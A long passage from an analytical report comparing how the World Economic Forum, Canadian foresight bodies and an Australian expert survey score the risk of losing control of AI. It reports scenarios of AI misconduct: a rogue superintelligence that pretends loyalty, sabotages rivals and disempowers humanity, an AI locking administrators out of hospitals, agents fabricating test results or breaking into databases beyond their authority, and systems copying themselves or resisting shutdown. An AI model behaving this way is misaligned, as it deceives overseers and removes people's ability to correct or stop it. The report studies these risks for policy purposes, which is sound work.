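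The Forum did ask one question about likelihood, in which respondents had to pick the single risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar weapons) came first with 18 per cent, and AI came eighth with 4 per cent, or about fifty people. A count of first choices does not give probabilities, since AI would have received no votes if every respondent had thought it the second most likely crisis.

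### The end of the likelihood scores

Earlier editions included likelihood scores. For the *Global Risks Landscape 2017* (World Economic Forum, 2017), respondents scored each risk's likelihood and, separately, its impact on a scale from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic). The *Global Risks Report 2021* (World Economic Forum, 2021) still named the "highest likelihood risks" of the next ten years, including extreme weather and cybersecurity failure.

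The Forum rebuilt its survey for the *Global Risks Report 2022* (World Economic Forum, 2022) and did not ask for a probability in any of the six parts. Respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage they could do within ten years. The Forum explained that people could answer "with more confidence" by ranking risks than by rating them from 1 to 5. It gave no reason in its technical notes for dropping likelihood. The nearest substitute was a question about when each risk would become a critical threat: within two years, in two to five, or in five to ten.

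Ratings had returned by the 2024 edition, on the present scale of 1 to 7, but likelihood scores had not, so the 2021 edition was the last to include them. Up to that edition, readers could look for wildcards in the Forum's data by picking out risks with a low likelihood score and a high impact score. Since 2022, they have not been able to do this for AI or any other risk.

### AI in the rankings of 2024 to 2026

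The ranks for "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" have hardly changed in three years:

| Edition | Risks on the list | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th |

The ten-year rank for 2024 comes from *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024). The *Global Risks Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) gives the two-year ranks for 2024 and 2025. Its chapter on the longer term ranks AI sixth.

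In the 2026 report, AI ranks 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk. But the severity score for biodiversity loss rises by more than the score for AI.

An average also hides how much respondents disagree. The World Economic Forum published the spread of answers on AI in the 2024 edition, which used a survey from autumn 2023. Twelve per cent of respondents expected severe harm from AI within two years, scoring it 6 or 7, while 52 per cent scored it 3 or less. The average was about 3.6. Over ten years, 51 per cent scored it 6 or 7, only 14 per cent scored it 3 or less, and the average was 5.3.

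More than a quarter of respondents gave AI the top score, 7, for the decade. Someone expecting mass unemployment and someone expecting human extinction would both have to choose 7, so the Forum's scale, like the British matrix, does not distinguish between outcomes once they reach the top score.

### What the AI entry covers

Appendix A of the Global Risks Report 2026 defines the AI risk in one sentence, as the harm that progress in AI and related technology, generative AI included, does to people, companies, ecosystems or economies, whether or not anyone intended it. That covers a lost job, a biased loan decision, a forged video, a data centre that uses up a town's water and a drone that hits the wrong house. It also covers a system that nobody can switch off, though nothing in the wording suggests one. Unlike most of the other definitions, it includes no examples.

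Many of AI's harms would fit just as well under other headings. The entry for unemployment includes "displacement due to automation", and the one for misinformation includes fabricated content. The entry for critical infrastructure covers the shutdown of power, telecommunications or public utilities from almost any cause. If an AI system locked administrators out of hospitals and ports, as in Apollo Research's scenario, a respondent could reasonably count that as an infrastructure failure.

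The average score for AI doesn't show how much respondents worry about loss of control. One respondent may give AI a 5 mainly because of loss of control, while another who has never heard of it may give the same score because of jobs and deepfakes.

### "AI at large"

The World Economic Forum does discuss loss of control in the text of the report. In a section of the 2026 edition called "AI at large", the Forum looks ten years ahead at labour markets, society and the military.

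The Global Risks Report devotes about 600 words to jobs and gives widely differing estimates. In one, AI and other changes create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. In another, AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and pushes unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. In the Forum's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together, the owners of capital take most of the gains, and cities that depend on office work become a "white-collar rust belt".

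About 500 more words cover the effects on society. People who lose their jobs may also lose their sense of purpose, even if the state pays them an income. Students who rely on AI may not learn to think critically. Deepfakes may become so common that voters can no longer agree on basic facts, and politicians caught on film can claim the footage is fake. The Forum also includes air pollution from AI infrastructure, which could cause over $20 billion a year in public health costs in the United States by 2028.

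The Global Risks Report spends about 550 words on military uses of AI. AI systems may misidentify targets, and an enemy may corrupt their training data. Small groups may use AI to design biological weapons. In the most alarming example, an automated early-warning system misreads a missile test, the other side's AI system responds, and a war begins before any leader has made a decision.

The Forum calls loss of control "the ultimate threat to societies" but gives it only two paragraphs, about 145 words, a quarter of the space it gives to jobs. It argues that people can lose power even without explosive growth in AI capabilities, because human influence over the economy, culture and government wears away as AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over one function after another. It cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, for this idea. The Forum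 adds that companies that use AI agents to develop further AI agents may stop understanding how their own systems work, and that the faster progress would leave regulators even less time.

This is the slow form of loss of control, the passive ceding that the *Singapore Consensus* includes, and it is too gradual to be a wild card by Petersen's standard. Neither paragraph describes a system that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. The missile example comes closest to a sudden loss of control, but the Forum discusses it as a military accident.

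The recommendations have the same emphasis. The Forum wants governments and businesses to pay for retraining, extend social protection, and watch labour markets as closely as financial ones. It also calls for minimum safety standards, above all for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, and compares the cooperation this would require to the safeguards on nuclear and biological weapons. Such standards might well reduce the risk of losing control, but no recommendation covers how to detect that control is being lost or how to regain it.

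The report mentions loss of control once more, in its section on quantum computing. The Forum expects machine learning and quantum computing to speed each other up, and writes that "this may lead to situations in which humans lose control". It does not describe any such situation, and the section moves on to encryption.

### X factors, future shocks and the ranked list

The Forum has often kept its strangest risks apart from the ranking. The 2013 edition had a chapter, written with the editors of the journal Nature, on "X factors" beyond the 50 risks in that year's survey. The five X factors, which did not include AI, were runaway climate change, drugs and devices that enhance the mind, rogue geoengineering, the cost of longer lives and the discovery of alien life.

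The AI discussions of 2015 and 2017 were different because they expanded on a risk already in the ranking, where AI was one example in a general entry on harmful technology. In 2015 the Forum discussed AI and synthetic biology in a section on emerging technologies and warned that some of the risks could be existential. The 2017 edition had a chapter on how to assess the risk of AI.

The Forum returned to the method of the X factors with its "future shocks" of 2018 and 2019. Each edition included ten short stories about sudden breakdowns, which were not part of the survey and were not scored. One 2018 story imagines "AI weeds", simple programs that spread until they choke the internet, and contrasts them with the more familiar idea of a superintelligence that takes control from humans. The weeds are a fair example of a harm that is hard to remove but does not threaten anyone's survival. A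 2019 story is about machines that read and exploit people's emotions.

Later editions continued the practice under other names. In 2021 the World Economic Forum put "Foresight on Frontier Risks" in a postscript, long after the survey results. In the 2024 edition, the Forum uses much the same vocabulary as the futurists in boxes headed "The next global shock?". It describes the release of ancient microbes from thawing permafrost as an "improbable" tail risk, climate manipulation by a country or company acting alone as "highly unlikely", and a secret breakthrough in quantum computing as "arguably a tail risk". The survey did not ask for any probabilities on which these labels could have been based.

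The Forum kept its X factors, future shocks and 2024 boxes separate from the ranked list, as is usual for wildcards. AI, however, had moved onto the ranked list by 2024. It also had its own chapter, "AI in charge", in which the Forum warned about self-improving models "handed increasing control over the physical world". The ranked entry brings AI an annual score and some headlines. This is less useful for loss of control, because the score applies to a whole category full of more common harms. A box on a system that nobody can shut down would have had less prestige, but readers would have known which danger it was about.

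### Why AI ranks so low over two years

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents see its harms as "still relatively distant", or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. This is the Forum's interpretation, since it did not ask anyone why they had given AI a low severity score. It invited written reasons only from people choosing the most likely crisis of 2026.

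The length of the forecast period would explain most of the figures. AI ranks much higher over the longer period, and respondents are also more pessimistic about technology in general. While 32 per cent expect a calm or stable technological outlook over two years, only 18 per cent expect one over ten.

It does not explain why AI came eighth among the most likely crises of 2026, a year within the two-year period. Respondents are probably split. Fifty people in a thousand who consider AI the most urgent danger are enough to place it eighth in a count of first choices, but they barely change the average. Most respondents would then see the risk as distant, while a minority strongly disagreed.

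In the Forum's other survey, of more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, some respondents saw AI as a near-term risk. They chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country within two years. AI came first in three countries and among the top five in 20, and it ranked as high as fourth in South-East Asia. The two surveys used different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable. The executives may well have been thinking of jobs.

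Some evidence also suggests that respondents count AI's harms under other risks. In the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five possible crises for the coming year, and 53 per cent picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", more than picked anything except extreme weather. A year later, according to *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (World Economic Forum, 2025), respondents named AI as a leading influence on misinformation.

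But overlap with other entries should lower AI's rank over ten years as well as over two. AI ranks fifth in the ten-year list, even though misinformation (fourth) and cyber insecurity (eighth) are also on it. Overlap can explain AI's lower two-year rank only if most of its harms in the next two years have their own entries, as deepfakes and fraud do, and its harms in the 2030s mostly do not. That is plausible, but the survey does not show what other harms respondents had in mind. No other entry mentions loss of control, so respondents who thought about it at all are more likely to have considered it distant than to have counted it under misinformation.

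The Forum seems somewhat uneasy about the low rank. In 2025, when AI ranked 31st, the Forum warned readers against complacency because the field was changing so fast, and asked in an article on the findings whether people were underestimating how soon the harm might come.

### Objections to the survey, and the Forum's reply

Critics of perception surveys usually begin with who answers them. The World Economic Forum publishes its respondents' sex, age, region and type of organisation, but not how many of them know much about AI. The choice of respondents affects the scores. *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021), by Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, compared several groups and found that scientists gave global risks systematically higher scores for likelihood and impact than business people did. Higher scores across the board need not change the order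 of the risks, but a panel of AI specialists would probably differ on AI in particular, which could change its rank. Some surveys do ask such specialists for probabilities.

Respondents also react to the news. Inflation ranked seventh in the two-year outlook in the 2024 edition, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth to first after a year of trade disputes. Some of this is sensible, since inflation does come and go, but swings of twenty places suggest that respondents partly report what they have just read about.

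AI's ranks show the opposite pattern. They barely moved from 2023 to 2025, while the technology changed a great deal. Respondents to the 2024 edition thought AI would be fairly harmless until 2026 but among the gravest risks by 2034. Respondents to the 2026 edition thought the same about 2028 and 2036. Both groups would be right if serious harm arrived in 2030. But if people simply think of AI as a problem for the next decade whenever they are asked, the two-year rank will stay low until after the harm has happened, and anyone waiting for it to rise will get no warning.

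Broad categories are the biggest problem for assessing loss of control. Averaging respondents' scores works tolerably well for pollution, because most respondents imagine roughly the same thing. The AI entry uses one score for both a rare catastrophe and harms that are already common and easier to picture.

The Forum writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions" and aims to focus leaders on emerging challenges "with a view to prevention and management". Leaders decide where attention and money go, so a survey of what worries them is useful for that purpose, even when they are wrong. The Forum also lets respondents nominate risks that are missing from the list, and it devotes long chapters to risks that rank low.

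However, the Forum publishes the answers as a ranking, and people use rankings to set priorities. An official choosing whether to prepare for inflation or loss of control will find inflation nine places above AI over two years and 26 places below it over ten. Neither comparison helps much, because the AI entry doesn't separate out loss of control. The survey would be far more useful for this purpose, with little extra work, if the Forum split the AI entry in two and brought back the likelihood question, even as a rough scale from 1 to 5.

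Respondents also answered the survey in 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026. The next edition should appear in January 2027, since the report usually comes out in January. If respondents have seen those incidents and still rank AI around 30th on the two-year horizon, the Forum will find it harder to argue that they merely consider the danger distant.

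## Canada: a foresight unit's ranking and a scenario exercise inside government

In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, ran a survey similar to the World Economic Forum's, but included a question about likelihood, which the Forum had dropped. About 500 people scored 35 possible disruptions, and "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth. A year later the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop where participants discussed scenarios rather than scoring them. One group assumed that an uncontrollable AI system existed and considered what governments could do about it.

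Survey respondents scored the likelihood of an AI event other than loss of control. The workshop dealt with loss of control directly but did not assign it a likelihood.

### How AI came sixth of 35

Policy Horizons Canada compiled the list in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) from published research, interviews with experts, conversations with policymakers and workshops with foresight practitioners. It then surveyed stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts inside and outside the federal government. Respondents scored each disruption from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for the impact it would have if it happened, and said when it could happen, from one year away to ten or more. Asking about impact "if it were to occur" avoids the ambiguity of the Forum's "likely impact". But the published wording sets no period for the likelihood question, so a high score could mean "likely by 2027" or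 "likely some day".

The unit averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined. AI was the tenth most likely and was not in the top ten for impact. On average, respondents expected it in six years, or around 2030. Policy Horizons Canada charts the average scores without printing the numbers, so the ranks are the most exact results available. *Misinformation, ecosystem collapse headline assessment of Canada’s disruption risks* (Beer, 2024) reports that only one disruption, people's inability to tell what is true, counted as high on both measures.

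The ranks allow a rough estimate of how harmful respondents thought AI would be. Respondents considered unaffordable housing, the sale of biological data, a mental health crisis and downward social mobility more likely than AI, but all four ranked below it overall. AI must therefore have scored higher than these four for impact, so it came somewhere between 11th and 31st on that measure.

Policy Horizons does not explain whether it added the two averages or multiplied them, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one disruption scores 4.5 for impact and 2.5 for likelihood, and another scores 3.5 for both. Adding gives each a total of 7, but multiplying gives the first 11.25 and the second 12.25. Multiplying therefore puts wildcards, which combine high impact with low likelihood, at a disadvantage.

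Either way, the impact scale has the same ceiling problem as the British matrix and the Forum's ratings. The list includes both a world war and Canada's failure to attract skilled immigrants, but every average fell between 2 and 5, so the worst disruption scored less than two and a half times as high as the mildest.

### What "runs wild" means

The description is much tamer than the title, which suggests machines that nobody can stop. In the description, AI improves quickly and spreads everywhere, society "cannot keep up", and few people know where others are using AI or in what way.

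In Policy Horizons' discussion of possible effects, competition pushes developers to cut corners, and regulators fall behind in preventing misuse. Companies collect data without adequate rules, biased systems deepen inequality, undetectable AI-generated content divides the population, and data centres use up energy and water. Policy Horizons comes closest to describing loss of control when it writes that AI "exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" and puts essential services at risk. It does not say whether a person directs the AI in that case, or whether anyone can stop it.

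This is a failure to govern AI. It could lead to loss of control, since a society that doesn't know where its AI systems are running would struggle to notice that one had escaped. But the failure could also last for decades while people remained fully able to switch off every system. The likelihood score is therefore almost no guide to how likely respondents thought loss of control was. They may have rated the failure fairly likely because much of the description arguably fitted 2024 already.

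The survey also asked respondents to imagine that one of seven disruptions had happened and to pick two others that it would make more likely. AI is one of six closely linked disruptions, which also include cyberattacks on infrastructure, the breakdown of democratic systems and overwhelmed emergency services. Policy Horizons concludes that these links make each of the six even more likely. That doesn't follow, because a respondent who scored cyberattacks 4 out of 5 may already have allowed for the help attackers would get from AI. The links are better evidence that several of the disruptions could happen together, which matters to emergency planners and doesn't show up in a ranked list.

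### Two neighbours and a world war

The entries just above and below AI show how the ranking treats an event that people consider severe but distant.

| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Expected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires run the world | 5th | 5th | below 10th | 5 years |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6th | 10th | below 10th | 6 years |
| Vital natural resources are scarce | 7th | below 10th | 10th | 8 years |

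Respondents thought a shortage of water, sand and critical minerals would do more harm than AI running wild but was less likely, and it ranked one place lower. The shortage has the latest expected date of the combined top ten, but that did not directly affect its rank, because Policy Horizons displays the time horizon and leaves it out of the combined score. This method disadvantages distant dangers less than the Forum's two-year ranking does. Some respondents may still have lowered the shortage's rank by rating it less likely because it seemed far away, but the results don't show how many did.

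World war ranked first for impact but missed the combined top ten. A separate entry for permanent loss of control would probably have missed it too, since respondents could hardly have scored its impact much higher than that of a world war, and many would have thought it less likely.

Policy Horizons' analysts saw the problem and corrected for it by hand. They picked eight "underanticipated" disruptions, including world war and a civil war in the United States, that they thought deserved more consideration than their scores alone would give them. They explain that people sometimes see high-impact disruptions as improbable because they find them too difficult to imagine or prepare for. This is a good reason not to trust a low likelihood score for an unprecedented event, and few registers state it so plainly. However, the analysts could only pick from events already on the list, and one of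 those, "Homemade bioweapons go viral", appears in neither the combined top ten nor the underanticipated eight.

### The Ottawa workshop

Intelligence analysts at the Privy Council Office had compiled their own two-page, unscored list of AI risks in May 2023. The Government of Canada (2024) later released it to a public inquiry into foreign interference. The analysts thought that unexpected leaps in capability could bring "strategic surprise" and that unpredictable autonomous systems could cause accidents or escalate a conflict, but they did not list loss of control.

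On 26 March 2025, the same office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Policy Horizons staff led two of the groups. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the scenarios and a summary of the workshop. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets others repeat remarks without naming the speaker, so readers cannot tell whether a remark came from an intelligence officer or a software company. The paper does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations, and it is not Canadian government policy.

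The organisers began with three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities will grow (five possibilities), whether people will be able to control the systems (two), and how many developers will be at the frontier (three). Together these give 30 combinations. They chose five for the year 2030, three of which involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks:

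- *AI Stall*: capabilities barely improve, but people use AI everywhere and criminals misuse it.
- *Precarious Precipice*: AI outperforms people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from matching them at all of them.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more rival companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- *Hyperpower*: a single company or state controls the only one.
- *Rogue ASI*: one or more superintelligences exist and nobody can control them.

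Policy Horizons' "runs wild" entry would fit comfortably into either of the first two.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios, arguing that these are more challenging and that governments usually neglect them. British advice is the opposite, to steer workshops away from dystopian perspectives. Because of this preference, the selection is not a forecast. Three scenarios in five include superintelligence by 2030 because the organisers wanted to discuss it. In two scenarios, people control a superintelligence. The organisers consider this highly unlikely on such a short timescale, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

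### How loss of control figured

The scenarios include both very slow and very fast loss of control. In Precarious Precipice, companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI that people gradually stop mattering to the economy and politics. In Rogue ASI, a system with its own goals pretends to be loyal, recruits people to act for it, sabotages its competitors, and finally destroys or disempowers humanity.

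The cases in between are nearly absent. Of the 30 combinations, 15 involve uncontrollable AI, and in 12 of those the system falls short of superintelligence. The organisers selected none of these 12. They reasoned that less capable systems would be easier to control, and that controllable ones would spread further and so raise more problems of misuse. Precarious Precipice briefly mentions accidents with unreliable AI agents and a potential loss of control over some of them. The exercise therefore had no scenario devoted to a recoverable incident like the hospital lockout in Apollo Research's playbook, although emergency plans would help most in such incidents.

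The group that discussed Rogue ASI expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". It considered setting off electromagnetic pulses around the world to destroy electronics, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation and the loss of much human knowledge. More practical suggestions included isolated computer networks, stockpiles, paper-based backup systems and citizen defence brigades, partly inspired by Cold War plans for life after a nuclear war. The participants also wanted more research on keeping AI under control and, above all, an international agreement to prevent anyone from building such a system.

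That last conclusion depends a good deal on the scenario's premise that once a rogue superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it". That premise leaves prevention as the only good option. In the closing session, several participants questioned this and suggested looking for things a superintelligence would be bad at. If the superintelligence had needed a particular data centre for its first six months, participants would probably have discussed who could order engineers to cut the power.

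The participants did not vote on which scenario was worst. One participant thought the riskiest were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands", which points to Hyperpower. Some who discussed a China-controlled superintelligence called it the worst thing that could happen. The workshop summary calls Rogue ASI perhaps the most existentially threatening. These judgements have conflicting implications, because spreading control among more developers would reduce the danger of tyranny but make it harder to stop the race that cautious companies lose to reckless ones in Rogue ASI.

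Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. They cite the scenarios' increasing plausibility, the scale of the dangers, and timelines that could be as short as one or two years. Urgent assessment and preparation were also among the participants' priorities.

### Scoring an event and assuming one

Policy Horizons asked respondents to score 35 disruptions on three questions each, a total of 105 judgements. A respondent who spent an hour on them would have had about 34 seconds for each, whereas participants in the Ottawa scenario exercise spent a whole day on one technology.

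Officials can use the survey to compare how respondents rated AI with how they rated water shortages or a housing crisis. A minister with a limited budget has to make such comparisons, and a workshop on AI alone cannot help with them. But a short description and an average score don't show what the government should do. Policy Horizons asks who should prepare for each disruption and leaves the answer to its readers.

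Assuming that the event will happen can reveal gaps that exist however likely it is, such as the lack of an official with the authority to disconnect a data centre. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make use of this in their list of "no regrets" policies, which would be useful in most or all of the scenarios. The list includes better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers, and archives that would survive a shutdown of the internet. One participant compared such measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

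Cass-Beggs and da Mota call measures that matter mainly in one scenario "necessary bets". For Rogue ASI, these include the ability to prevent the creation of a superintelligence anywhere in the world. They think it may be necessary to implement both kinds of policy as soon as possible, and this argument does depend on a probability. They argue that even if the chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans. The 5 per cent is an illustration, and it refers to the arrival of the technology. If people then failed to control it in four cases out of five, the chance of losing control would be 4 per cent, which a British risk owner would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood.

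The argument is a strong reason to make plans, which cost little, but a weaker reason to carry out every plan, because the same reasoning applies to any sufficiently terrible event and no government can afford to act on all of them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the costs of acting now as "relatively modest" compared with the risks and benefits at stake, but they give no figures. Some of their proposals would cost little, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence, enforced by inspectors, would be expensive and could delay valuable technology. A treasury official would reasonably ask how likely the danger is, a question the workshop deliberately set aside.

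### What the Canadian government did next

Policy Horizons Canada, which produced the ranking, has continued to work on AI and now also uses the workshop's scenario method. In *Foresight on AI* (2025), it presents ten insights and asks readers which assumptions about the technology they should challenge before basing decisions on them. In *Foresight on AI* (2026), it explores longer-term risks and opportunities through four scenarios, which it offers "not as predictions".

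Canada's nearest equivalent to the British register, the National Risk Profile, does not assess AI. Public Safety Canada's *The First Public Report of the National Risk Profile* (2023) calls it the country's first strategic, national-level risk assessment. The report covers earthquakes, wildland fires and floods, with a chapter on pandemics. The second round deals with heat, hurricanes and space weather, according to Public Safety Canada's *Future of the National Risk Profile*. Later rounds may add hazards caused by people, divided into non-malicious and "adaptive and malicious" ones. An AI system that resisted shutdown would be adaptive without anyone intending harm, so it would be as hard to place in these categories as it is among British accidents and attacks. The question may not come up soon. The government's catalogue lists the profile as a biennial series, but in August 2026 the profile's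 main page still presented the report on the first three hazards.

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, and its aims include stronger national AI safety capabilities (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending, of which $50 million, about 2 per cent, goes to the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Swensrude, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, 2026). The dates are consistent with the workshop having influenced the strategy, but no decision or budget line is known to cite either exercise. The lack of citations is only weak evidence that the exercises had no effect, since an official who attended the Ottawa workshop could have argued for the money without mentioning the workshop in writing.

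In a statement that same month, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), which handles incidents as they happen, treated the most capable AI models as a cyber security problem. It advised organisations to check their suppliers' defences and report suspected incidents early.

Politicians and academics have used both exercises more openly. A column from Canada's NDP, a left-wing party, calls AI running wild very important and suggests that the ranking may help guide policy. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian academic network, writes that the workshop concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had written about preparing for a range of futures that included the possibility of such systems. The network's summary makes an assumption sound like a forecast, which can easily happen when a scenario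 is reported outside the workshop.

Advocates have also brought a proposed ban to Parliament. At a hearing of the House of Commons ethics committee, Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture called on Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. The workshop report recommends much the same for the whole world, but this does not show that the workshop influenced the hearing. The influence may have run the other way, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite earlier work by Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour, who testified alongside him.

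## Australia: AI threats scored with the British method

Neither the British nor the Canadian government has published a likelihood for loss of control. In 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, asked 64 experts in AI and governance to score it and four other AI threats on scales from the British risk assessment. The median answers were a 10–20 per cent chance that loss of control would cause harm in Australia within five years, and a catastrophic impact if it did. These scores put it in the same cell of the British risk matrix as a pandemic.

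The survey shows that experts can at least answer a question about loss of control that sets a fixed period and a defined amount of harm, and that other people can then dispute the answer, even though people often say the risk is too speculative to score. How far to trust the answer depends on who the experts were and what they had in mind.

### The authors and the five threats

The study, *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, came out on 19 August 2025. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, wrote it with Emily Grundy, Luke Freeman and a third co-author, Sherburn. Sadler is also the spokesperson for the campaign group Australians for AI Safety (2024), which announced the results in a press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

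The authors wanted an Australian AI Act. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on mandatory rules for high-risk AI until a "gap analysis" showed which risks existing regulators could handle. The authors offered their survey in response.

In Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, the charity defines the five threats:

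- *Unreliable agent actions*: an AI agent pursues the goal it was given, but incompetently. It might claim to have tested a system's security when it has made up the results.
- *Unauthorised agent actions*: an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority. Asked to do market research, it might break into confidential databases.
- *Open-weight misuse*: people remove the safety features from a model whose parameters the developer has published.
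- *Access to dangerous capabilities*: a model gives people specialist knowledge, such as how to build biological, chemical or cyber weapons.
- *Loss of control*: an AI system gets free of human control, for instance by copying itself or by "recursive self-improvement", which means that it makes itself better at making itself better. In the example, such a system changes its own code until people can no longer understand or control it.

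A longer description adds that an AI laboratory could lose control of a model that bypasses its containment measures. Neither description mentions whether people can regain control, which is half of Bengio and colleagues' definition, so both arguably cover recoverable and permanent cases.

### The scales and the answers

The experts first estimated the chance that each threat would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than 9 deaths, more than 18 casualties or a cost above A$20 million. Their answers had labels such as "likely or probable", for a chance of 55 per cent or more. These labels match the vocabulary of British intelligence analysts rather than the five bands of the National Risk Register.

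They then rated how severe the harm would be if it occurred. The top rating, "catastrophic", meant more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost above A$20 billion. The bands for deaths have the same limits as the British ones, but some of the labels differ. "Moderate", for example, means 9 to 40 deaths on the Australian scale and 41 to 200 on the British one.

| Threat | Experts giving it a chance of 55% or more | Experts expecting at least "significant" harm (over 40 deaths or A$200 million) | Experts rating safeguards inadequate |
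|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats but the most dangerous. Fifty-four per cent rated its impact as catastrophic, compared with 42 per cent for dangerous capabilities, 17 per cent for open-weight misuse and 9 per cent for unauthorised actions. They nevertheless made access to dangerous capabilities their top priority. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the chance of harm from that threat at 40–50 per cent and the likely toll at 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year.

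The experts disagreed widely about loss of control, which the median does not show. At least half put the chance at 20 per cent or lower, while about eleven thought harm more likely than not. About a quarter thought that the harm, if it came, would stay below "significant", which means no more than 40 deaths. These people and the 54 per cent seem unlikely to have been imagining the same event. Some were probably thinking of a model that escapes and is caught, and others of one that is never caught.

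### Which cell loss of control reaches

A chance of 10–20 per cent within five years falls in the British band of 5–25 per cent, which scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood. More than 1,000 deaths scores 5 for impact. In The Strategist, the authors also describe loss of control as similar to pandemics in likelihood and consequence, and call its likelihood "far from a remote chance".

The placement is uncertain because the likelihood and impact scores are for different events. British risk owners estimate the likelihood and impact of the same severe scenario, whereas the Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold and then rated severity separately. If the chance of moderate or worse harm were 15 per cent, for example, loss of control would stay in the pandemic's cell only if at least a third of the harmful cases were catastrophic. If only one in ten were, the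 chance of a catastrophe would be 1.5 per cent and the likelihood score would drop to 3.

Taking separate medians for likelihood and impact can also produce a combination that no expert chose. For example, if one expert gives a 15 per cent chance of moderate harm, another a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and a third a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, the medians are 15 per cent and "catastrophic". The real experts' median impact score was also only narrowly "catastrophic". It would have fallen to "severe", or 4 on the British scale, if three or four of them had picked a lower band.

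The paper also describes the harm as annual, whereas the British register scores the damage from a single scenario. A thousand deaths a year could come from one disaster or from hundreds of small failures, and a government would prepare for the two differently.

None of this is much reason to leave loss of control off a register. If the experts overestimated the likelihood tenfold, the comparison with pandemics would fail, but the true figure would still be 1–2 per cent, which scores 3. Even if they overestimated it a hundredfold, loss of control would fall in the lowest band, where the British register already lists some risks.

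The same article makes a bolder claim, that all five AI threats exceed traditional national-security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. The evidence for this is weak. British analysts estimate the chance of an attack over two years, while the Australian experts estimated the chance of harm from AI over five. The British figures also refer to specific, severe attacks, whereas harm from AI counted if it caused A$20 million of damage anywhere in the country, which one bad software failure at a large bank could cost.

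### Who the experts were

Australians for AI Safety describes the 64 as experts from top universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Good Ancestors says their fields included AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. Neither the press release nor the article in The Strategist explains how they were recruited, how many declined, or whether any of the 64 had used the British method before.

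The median is too high if people who think loss of control is a fantasy declined to take part. They had little reason to spend time scoring it for Good Ancestors, a charity that describes it on its *AI Safety* page as one of the two key risks from AI. The press release quotes three contributors besides the authors. All three warn of dangers from AI, and one calls the present course "a dangerous gamble". These quotations are poor evidence about the other 61 contributors, because a press officer chooses quotations for effect.

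The panel was also more qualified to answer some questions than others. A lawyer can say which regulator has power over an AI developer but may have little insight into whether a model will copy itself. The finding that safeguards are inadequate therefore seems more reliable than the likelihood estimate. According to the paper, one agency oversees AI in medical devices and another in aviation, but no one is responsible for general-purpose AI. Still, "inadequate" is an easy answer for a threat that few laws mention, and an expert could choose it while thinking the threat too remote to deserve a law.

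Good Ancestors chose the threats, wrote the definitions and headlines, and had policies to promote. But it published results that were inconvenient for a campaign about loss of control, including that threat's low likelihood relative to the others. It also accepts that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. Its best answer to doubts about the panel is an offer to let regulators and security agencies repeat the exercise with its methodology, definitions and scenarios. An agency with classified information and its own choice of experts could provide a much better test, but none is known to have taken up the offer.

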